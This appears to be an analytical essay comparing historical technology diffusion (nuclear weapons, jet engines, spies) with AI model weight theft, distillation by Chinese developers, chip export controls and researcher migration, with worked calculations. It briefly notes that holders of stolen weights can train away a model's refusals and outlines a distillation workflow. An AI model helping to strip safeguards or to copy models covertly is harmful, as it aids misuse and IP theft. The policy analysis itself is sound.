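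Iraq could not solve the problem by buying technology. From the mid-1970s it bought modern equipment and relevant computer programs from Western companies, and it had money and a fairly large technical workforce. It still had no bomb in 1991. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had destroyed its main hope of getting plutonium, but a lack of skilled people held back both its uranium enrichment and its weapon design.

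### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore began testing whether a few capable physicists could design a nuclear bomb from published sources alone. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to want a bomb. The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates and knew almost nothing about weapons (National Security Archive, 2025). Robert Selden joined them a year later. They could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory for calculations or experiments, but only in writing, so that nobody's reactions could give them a hint.

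The physicists submitted a final design in December 1966, after three person-years of work spread over two and a half years. Livermore evaluated the design but never built it. After the physicists' last briefing, a weapons designer told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but could have gone in an aircraft or a truck.

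This seems to contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi, but the experiment left out most of the work that had given earlier programmes trouble. According to Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, the rules told the physicists to assume that any material could be made in any shape. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, add that the laboratory also set aside the production of nuclear material and all engineering problems. Compare the effort with that of the 1,000 people working on British weapons in 1952:

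3 person-years ÷ 1,000 people × 365 ≈ 1 day

The experiment took about as much labour as the British weapons staff supplied in a day. The two findings are consistent if designing a bomb on paper is a small part of making one.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the limiting factor was access to plutonium and uranium, not scientific know-how. The experiment can't show that, because the physicists never had to shape the materials or make the parts fit. They also had advantages a small country might lack. Livermore's experts handled their requests, and the physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible. James Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated the project, did not think just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

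The experiment weakens one part of the case for tacit knowledge. The three physicists produced a credible first design without having trained under experienced designers, although two Livermore reviewers disagreed with some of their calculations and thought they were too confident in their prediction of the explosion's force. MacKenzie accepts that a country wanting only a crude bomb might need much less skill than past programmes acquired, though nobody is known to have tried. Both sets of evidence fit Dennis's view that missing tacit knowledge is a "show slower", which delays a programme but doesn't stop it.

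### How far a leader can close each channel

Sales and gifts are the easiest channel to close, because the leader can refuse to make them. It may lose export income or an ally's goodwill if it refuses, and another supplier may step in. Stopping after transfers have begun works less well, as Britain found with the Nene and the Soviet Union with China's nuclear programme.

A leader can make espionage harder by telling each worker less, but this slows its own work, as the Nth Country Experiment suggests. The physicists could communicate with the support staff only in writing, so they spent a great deal of time wording requests and put off some questions for fear of looking foolish. Frank thought they also missed the benefit of defending their ideas before talented colleagues. The scientists' open meetings at Los Alamos helped the project, but they also helped Fuchs spy on it.

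The only sure way to prevent a weapon's capture is to keep it away from the enemy, which makes it of little use in a war. Britain used the magnetron and soon lost one to Germany, but Germany copied it too late to matter. If the leading country expects to replace a weapon before a rival can copy it, using it is usually worth the risk.

It is hard to keep experts from leaving without mistreating them. The United States held Qian Xuesen for five years, which gave him a strong reason to help China afterwards. Paying experts to stay is kinder, but some will still leave. Dennis notes that American programmes tried to stop former Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills abroad, yet one scientist appears to have taught Iranian engineers about detonators.

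A leader cannot stop a rival from inventing a technology independently, but it may be able to deny the rival a material or machine it needs. This also works against a rival that has stolen the design. Most efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have taken this form, including export controls, Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor and the Stuxnet computer worm, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. The cost can be high, and the rival may find another route. After the raid, Iraq turned to uranium enrichment, which was harder but easier to hide from bombers. Denial works best when a technology depends on something rare and difficult to make. Radar needed mostly ordinary radio parts, so Britain could not have kept it from Germany in this way.

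## AI model weights, stolen and published

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who obtains them has a working product and can copy it in hours, but needs many advanced chips to use it on a large scale. As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading American model's weights. Chinese companies publish the weights of their own models, which trail the best American ones by about four to seven months.

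### What a thief would have

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a very large model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. If each takes up one byte, or eight bits, the whole model fills 2.8 terabytes. A connection that carries a billion bits a second could move it in:

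2.8 × 10^12 × 8 ÷ 10^9 = 22,400 seconds ≈ 6.2 hours

Transferring the weights, at two bytes each, would take about 12 hours. Soviet industry took 20 months to build its first copy of a captured B-29, and many parts still differed from the original. A copied file is identical to the original, and the thief can easily make more copies.

Developers train their models to refuse some dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can remove those limits by training the model further. If a change fails, they can delete that copy and start again from another.

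A thief would learn much less about how to build the next model. The weights show a model's size and structure, but not what data its developer collected, which experiments failed or how the staff kept a long training run going. Soviet engineers had a similar problem with the Nene's turbine blades. A report by RAND, an American research institute, calls some of this know-how "algorithmic insights" and finds them harder to protect than weights because they are not all in one place.

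### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company involved plans for the hardware and software used to train models, not weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents in 2022 and 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described Google's own AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming the chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

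On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Jurors heard that he had applied for a Chinese government talent programme and had written that he wanted to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, let the trade-secret convictions stand but threw out the espionage counts, because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

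On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing against his conviction.

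Ding's case resembles A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge plans, since both men took documents from an employer and planned to lead the project that used them. But Khan had a government behind him. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. If that is true, the theft saved China no time. A better-organised recipient would still have needed a factory able to make the chips, much as the Soviet Union needed plants to use Fuchs's information on enriching uranium.

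### How well companies protect their weights

The lack of a confirmed theft is only modest evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice the theft, or may notice and keep quiet. Historians learned about Oscar Seborer's spying at Los Alamos more than 70 years after it happened.

A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap* in the newsletter attacksurfaceai. Staff messages are more likely to contain know-how than model weights.

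An earlier RAND report, from 2024, set out five levels of security. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. Level 5 could plausibly stop the most capable states even when the theft is one of their top priorities. The levels are demanding because a defender has many weaknesses to cover. The report identified 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

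Companies do not publish their levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading companies were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and that a few might have begun on level 4. The newsletter attacksurfaceai put them at about level 3 in 2026. Anthropic has promised protection against states once its models can dramatically speed up AI research, but the newsletter ailabwatch argues that the company does not seem on track to provide it by 2027. Specialists were still defining level 5 in May 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of a standard for AI data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

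If these estimates are roughly right, a capable state that made the theft a priority could probably succeed. Perhaps one already has, undetected. Or the weights may be less worth stealing than they seem, since anyone can download a model that is only some months behind, and a thief needs chips to run a stolen one.

### Publishing weights as a gift

RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes closed models, which people can use only through an interface the developer controls, from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run, inspect or train further. France chose to help Israel and could have refused another country, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose who gets them.

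A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, whereas the Soviet Union could at least delay China's plutonium reactor by recalling its experts. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse.

In the nuclear cases, the supplier was well ahead of the recipient. The most capable open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, which are behind the leading American ones. Releasing these models therefore does little to help China catch up with the United States, except where one Chinese company learns from another. It does much more for countries with little AI research of their own, because they can get a nearly up-to-date model without training one.

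American companies publish weights too, but hold back their best models. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 141 on an index of general ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150. The published model also scored slightly below o1, a closed model that OpenAI had been selling since the previous December. Similarly, Rolls-Royce had more powerful engines in development when Britain sold the Nene.

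### How far behind are the published models?

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 matched the level the best closed models had reached, on average, four months earlier. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The measured lag depends on how a researcher defines "the same level", because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5, which was more than eight months old, but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Epoch's main method would count Kimi as level with Gemini unless Gemini's lead was statistically significant. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

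Later estimates for particular skills are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and another for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports AISI's estimate for cyber capabilities.

| What the researchers compared | Published | Lag of open-weight models |
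|---|---|---|
| General ability, main method (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability, stricter method (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 6 months |
| Cyber capabilities (AISI, as reported by Semafor) | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The true lag in general ability may be longer. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. The leading companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so outsiders can't test them.

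All these figures measure how long ago the leaders reached the follower's present level. The lead that today's best American models hold will be known only when a rival matches them. For example, scaling01 estimated in July that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the backward measure, but predicted from recent trends that Moonshot would need until late December 2026 to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on 7 April. That would be a lead of about eight and a half months, with a likely range of seven to ten and a half. This forecast is less certain than the backward measure, but it is more relevant to a government deciding what a secret is worth.

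### Why weights need chips

A computer has to keep a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. Suppose that each chip has 280 gigabytes of memory, roughly as much as Nvidia's B300. A model of 2.8 terabytes then needs:

2,800 ÷ 280 = 10 chips

In practice it needs somewhat more, because each conversation also takes up memory. Renting a B300 chip cost about $7 an hour in late November 2026, so one copy would cost a little over $70 an hour to run. A small government or a criminal group could afford that. A state that wanted 10,000 copies to write software or search for weaknesses in foreign networks would need at least 100,000 chips.

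A thief with few chips would also struggle to make money from a stolen model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not sell access to one as cheaply as OpenAI does, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. That makes stealing for profit less tempting, but it would not discourage a state that wanted the model for its own spies or soldiers.

Stolen weights would spare the thief the computing power that went into training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train Kimi K2.5, a model from January 2026. Its much less certain figure for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25:

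6.6 × 10^25 ÷ (5.8 × 10^24) ≈ 11

By these figures, someone who stole GPT-5 would have obtained the results of 11 times as much computing as Moonshot used for its own model. The thief would still need that kind of computing power to train a successor. A shortage of chips therefore makes it harder for a rival both to match the current model and to train the next one, and theft helps less with the second. The plutonium shortage limited the Soviet bomb in a similar way, except that the Soviet Union could not use the stolen design at all until it had some plutonium.

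### Chip sales and the rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China for years, and smugglers have tried to get around the controls. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions that prosecutors in Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation, and that the co-founder of the server maker Super Micro faces charges over exports to China.

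Chinese companies also used the chips without importing them, by renting computing power in other countries. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences and aims to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of this computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot releases a major model about every six months and expects the interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

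A simple calculation shows what that could do to the gap. According to scaling01, OpenAI and Moonshot have each been gaining about 14 points a year on Epoch's index. Suppose that Moonshot is 5 points behind the leader and that each new model brings the same gain as before:

now: 5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4 months behind

after a year at half the pace: (5 + 7) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 10 months behind

This is close to the worst case for Moonshot, because the rule requires licences rather than banning all rentals, and the company might improve its models more with each release. But the leader could also speed up. Anthropic had been gaining 25 points a year by the same estimate.

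Evidence from Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is harder to interpret. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person said that the new rule could push the launch into 2027, but the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing rivals from training on their models' answers. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which it says performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, Z.AI has partly made up for a shortage of chips with better design, since GLM-5.4 needs three of the 280-gigabyte chips and Kimi K3 needs ten.

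Renting out chips is much safer for the leader than Britain's sale of the Nene was. Soviet engineers could take the Nenes apart, but a company that rents a chip in Malaysia never has the chip in its laboratory, and the supplier can cut off access. Chips that a country has already bought or smuggled are more like the Nene, because the supplier can't switch them off by changing a rule. But a modern chip is far harder to reproduce than a 1946 jet engine, and newer chips soon outperform it.

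### How much time a theft could save

Stealing a model can at most bring the thief level with the company it came from. If scaling01's forecast is right, a Chinese company that had stolen Mythos Preview at its launch would have saved about eight and a half months. Copying the B-29 and the Sidewinder saved the Soviet Union years because its own designers were years behind. Theft can't save a close rival that much time, and the thief would fall behind again when the victim released its next model, as the Soviet Union did after building the Tu-4, its copy of the B-29.

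A thief could save more by stealing the companies' unreleased models, which may be well ahead of anything their customers can use. A stolen model could also increase the saving by helping to build its successor, which a captured bomber could not do. Good models already write the specialised code that makes experiments run faster on a given set of chips, and scaling01 notes that this saves researchers time and money. How much a rival would gain depends on whether it has enough chips to run those experiments.

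The third is that a rival may need only one model, just as one copied bomb design was enough to end the American monopoly. If a model could find serious flaws in most of the world's software, a state that stole it could do great damage before the victim's next model appeared. The thief could also tell almost at once whether the stolen model worked by running it on a few public tests and comparing the scores, whereas Kurchatov's physicists spent years checking what the spies sent them.

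## Distillation, or training a model on a rival's answers

A rival that can't steal a model's weights may still be able to pay to use the model. Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this to American models on a huge scale, while Chinese officials call it a standard technique. Distillation probably saves a follower a lot of computing power, but not enough to catch up with the leaders by itself.

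### How a student learns from a teacher's probabilities

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted to turn large, slow models into small ones that used little enough computing power to serve many users. A model that recognises pictures gives a probability to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. For a picture of a BMW, it might give "garbage truck" a very low probability and "carrot" a far lower one. A small model trained on these probabilities learns which things resemble each other, which it could not learn from the label "BMW" alone.

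The teacher first gives each answer *i* a score, *z*, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of answer *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ ÷ *T*) ÷ sum of exp(*z* ÷ *T*) over all answers

*T* is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the small ones have more influence on the student. Suppose that the teacher gives a photograph of a BMW these scores:

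| Answer | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.75% | 70% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.25% | 21% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.005% | 9% |

Training reduces the student's loss, a number that grows as its probabilities, *q*, move away from the teacher's, *p*:

loss = −sum of *p*ᵢ × ln *q*ᵢ

If the student starts at 40 per cent for BMW and 30 per cent for each of the others, at the same temperature of 5:

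loss = −(0.70 × ln 0.40 + 0.21 × ln 0.30 + 0.09 × ln 0.30) ≈ 1.00

The loss is lowest, about 0.79, when the student matches the teacher exactly. To match it, the student has to lower its probability by 21 percentage points for the carrot but only 9 for the garbage truck.

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples, so it could learn about 3s only from the probability the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits. After they corrected the smaller network's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test.

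### What an outsider can use

Companies that sell access to their best models usually provide only text. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, gives GPT-5 and Claude as examples. In the case above, a customer who asked the teacher 1,000 times at normal temperature would get "BMW" about 997 times and "garbage truck" two or three times. "Carrot" would come up about once in 22,000 answers.

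The outsider's student therefore trains on the answers themselves. If it gives "BMW" a 40 per cent chance and the teacher's answer is "BMW":

loss = −ln 0.40 ≈ 0.92

This loss falls to zero as the probability the student assigns to "BMW" approaches 1, and it contains nothing about trucks or carrots. *Knowledge Distillation of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2024) calls this hard-label distillation and the original method soft-label distillation.

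A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The student's loss on a whole answer is the sum of its losses on the tokens:

loss = −sum of ln *q*(token, given the question and all earlier tokens)

*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) used this approach to train small translation models on a larger model's translations. The student gets much less information from each token than it would from the full probabilities, but a long answer has thousands of tokens and may also show how the teacher solved the problem.

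An outsider who wants to teach a student to program, for example, would:

1. collect programming problems;
2. save the teacher's solutions, with the reasoning if the teacher shows it;
3. run the code and discard solutions that fail;
4. train the student to predict the remaining solutions token by token;
5. let the student attempt new problems and reward it for correct solutions, a method called reinforcement learning.

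In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small distillation project. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. The project appears in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

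Training on text has a disadvantage besides the missing probabilities. According to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), the text mixes the teacher's decisions with its writing style, and a small student uses some of its limited capacity to imitate the style.

### Why it resembles reverse engineering

In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman compare distillation to reverse engineering, since the rival starts from a working product without the maker's plans. The copy may differ internally from the original. The K-13, the Soviet copy of the Sidewinder missile, used a different propellant, and a student model can differ from its teacher in size and structure.

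A distiller sees less of the product than Klimov's team of Soviet engineers saw of the Rolls-Royce Nene. The engineers could take the engine apart, while a distiller sees only the model's answers to its questions. But a distiller can train on those answers almost immediately, whereas Klimov's team had to turn measurements into drawings and then work out how to make the parts.

The seller also has more control. An AI company can watch how customers use its model and close suspicious accounts, whereas Rolls-Royce could do nothing about a Nene once it was in Moscow. But the company can't recover answers that a customer has already saved. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, adds that other Chinese developers can then distil from the first student model without using an American one.

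### Ordinary uses of distillation

Most developers use distillation on their own models. Hinton and colleagues combined ten speech-recognition models into one that was almost as accurate. OpenAI offers customers tools for making specialised versions of its models, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation in building Olmo 3, an open-weight model.

The White House accepts such uses. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, its chief technology adviser, wrote that legitimate distillation was vital to open innovation, but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" to steal American technology was unacceptable. The same day, according to Caixin Global (2026), the head of Nvidia published a letter, also signed by Meta and Microsoft, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection.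 Nvidia sells chips to developers of all kinds, so broad restrictions would reduce its sales.

### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

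| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, using software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, programming, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |

Anthropic caught MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

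OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a February memo to a congressional committee. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says that Google also documented that month attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models.

In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, issued a joint advisory on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also disputed DeepSeek's low training cost figure of $5.6 million because it left out the cost of the distilled data. The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely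 with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, an American official told Reuters. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) recounts that China's embassy in Washington had called earlier White House accusations "pure slander".

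Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account records, and the company competes with the developers it accused. But its claims are specific, and Reuters found that Chinese researchers openly describe training on American models' answers. That makes widespread distillation hard to doubt, though it doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers or its claim that accounts were fraudulent. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but don't tell companies to use American models.

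The legal position is less clear. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. The companies also face lawsuits from authors and publishers over their own training data. Those lawsuits affect sympathy for the companies without changing what rivals gain from distillation.

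### How much skill passes to the student

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a teacher model with published results. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on R1's answers. The table gives their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a difficult science test. Size here means the number of weights a model uses for each token.

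| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but little of its teacher's ability on GPQA, a four-choice test where guessing would score 25 per cent. A developer that tested only on MATH would greatly overestimate how much the student had learned from its teacher. Epoch AI similarly warns that distilled models may do well on particular tests but worse in general, especially when they have to recall facts.

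The amount of text needed is not very large. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that each exchange with Claude contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. For Moonshot and MiniMax together:

16.4 million × 10,000 to 25,000 ≈ 160 to 410 billion tokens

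Lambert thought this was enough to improve a model meaningfully, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. By the same arithmetic, those exchanges gave DeepSeek 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, close to the amount Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1. The number of tokens is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will improve. DeepSeek also had a strong model already, so it had less to learn from a small batch of answers than a weaker developer would have.

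### How much computing and time it saves

An Epoch AI author guesses that distillation could cut the computing power needed for a given level of broad ability several-fold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. The author treats that saving as an upper limit, since the Allen Institute also used other methods to build the model. A second piece of evidence is that human judges preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although the gap was bigger on other tests.

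The leading American companies have about ten times as much computing power as some Chinese rivals. If distillation cut a rival's needs to a third:

10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3

The rival would still be at more than a threefold disadvantage. The author also doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold gap.

A threefold saving can be converted into time if computing power is the rival's bottleneck. Suppose that the computing power it can use for training grows fourfold each year. Without distillation, it would have to wait for its supply to triple:

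ln 3 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.8 years, or about nine and a half months

This is probably too high for a company's whole programme, because distillation does not supply chips for experiments or for serving customers, and the company still has to do its own reinforcement learning. But even half that saving would be large for companies that are only months behind the American leaders.

### Is it the main reason the gap narrowed?

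An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the strongest argument against the official's view. It says that developers now mostly use distilled answers to give a model a start, and that the big gains then come from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. A teacher's answers are a poor substitute for those attempts. DeepSeek also trained an early version of R1 without any distilled examples of reasoning, which worked but was less efficient.

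Lambert agrees that reinforcement learning has made distillation less important. He argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as advanced physics, where American models are far ahead. The agencies said Moonshot had used data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the dates leave too little time for Fable 5 to have mattered.

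CNAS replies that a better start lets a model solve harder problems during reinforcement learning, so the early advantage grows. It adds that competitive companies would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if these campaigns were not worthwhile. That is good reason to think distillation is worth its cost, but the gain could still be modest, because distillation costs little compared with building data centres or paying experts to write solutions.

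Nobody outside the companies can directly measure the effect of distillation. A researcher would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Comparing test scores is also inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well on science and programming, which may be easier to distil, but a company short of chips would also choose to work on these skills.

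The evidence supports the people who called distillation one factor among several more than it supports the American official. If distillation cuts the computing power needed by a factor of three, other improvements must have made up much of the remaining difference. Distillation could still be the largest factor for a company such as MiniMax, which used Claude heavily, and a minor one for DeepSeek.

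### What happened when access tightened

In mid-2026 the newsletter Interconnected predicted that losing access to American models would set Chinese developers back temporarily and hurt independent companies more than large technology groups. OpenAI and Anthropic then made their models harder to distil, which partly tested the prediction.

One source in The Business Times' report partly blamed these safeguards for the delay to GLM-5.5 at Z.AI, an independent developer. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too. These accounts support the idea that distillation was valuable, but the sources are unnamed, and large models are often late for other reasons.

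The American rule on renting chips abroad makes it hard to tell what caused the later delays. The rule came too late to explain much of Z.AI's missed November target, but it could lengthen the delay. Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips, while Z.AI has started using its own data centre with Chinese chips. If Moonshot now falls much further behind than Z.AI, chips will be a more likely explanation than distillation.

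Chinese developers also found other models to distill. Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models, and The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many other companies turned to Gemini. The developers presumably kept the answers they had already collected. The delays of late 2026 therefore show the effect of losing access to some models, and losing all access could do more harm.

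### What the leading companies can still do

The leading companies can hide their models' reasoning, share information about suspicious accounts and check customers more carefully. The three American agencies also suggested giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers with no way of knowing. A company willing to accept that would still have to persuade its competitors to do the same, or distillers could switch to their models.

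Lambert thinks cutting off distillation completely is almost impossible, and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect. Uren also thinks chip controls are the stronger tool. A company could stop selling its best model to outside developers and offer it only inside its own products, but it would lose customers and revenue. If it kept the model entirely to itself, rivals would have none of its answers to train on.

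## AI researchers who move and methods that are rediscovered

Even a company that keeps its best model to itself can lose researchers, and rivals can still work out its methods. Most of the leading Chinese researchers who were in the United States in 2019 were still there in 2025, though a few who went home now run important projects. Methods spread more quickly. Three competitors released reasoning models within six months of OpenAI's first one.

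### How many researchers have gone to China?

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started with 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Exactly 100 of them had a first degree from a Chinese university and worked at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked in China and three had gone elsewhere. The loss to China was:

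1 − 0.90^(1/6) ≈ 1.7 per cent a year

The ten who went to China had an outsized influence. Five became professors at top universities, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and two founded companies. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023.

A newer count seems to point the other way. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* sampled more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference and found 41 per cent working in China and 34 per cent in the United States. In 2022 the shares were 27 and 46 per cent. But people with Chinese first degrees made up 57 per cent of the 2025 sample, and 69 per cent of them worked in China:

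0.57 × 0.69 ≈ 39 per cent of all the researchers

That is nearly all of China's 41 per cent. So China gained ground mainly because it produced more researchers and more of them worked at home, while the United States kept most of those it already had. The count can't separate people who never left China from those who went abroad and came back. Yang, who has a Chinese first degree and works in China, would look like someone who had never left.

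A widely repeated ratio has the same problem. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) says that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, only one person moved the other way. The underlying Carnegie figure compares Chinese graduates working in the United States with American graduates working in China. It leaves out Chinese researchers who returned to China, the group American officials worry about most.

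### Who built DeepSeek's models?

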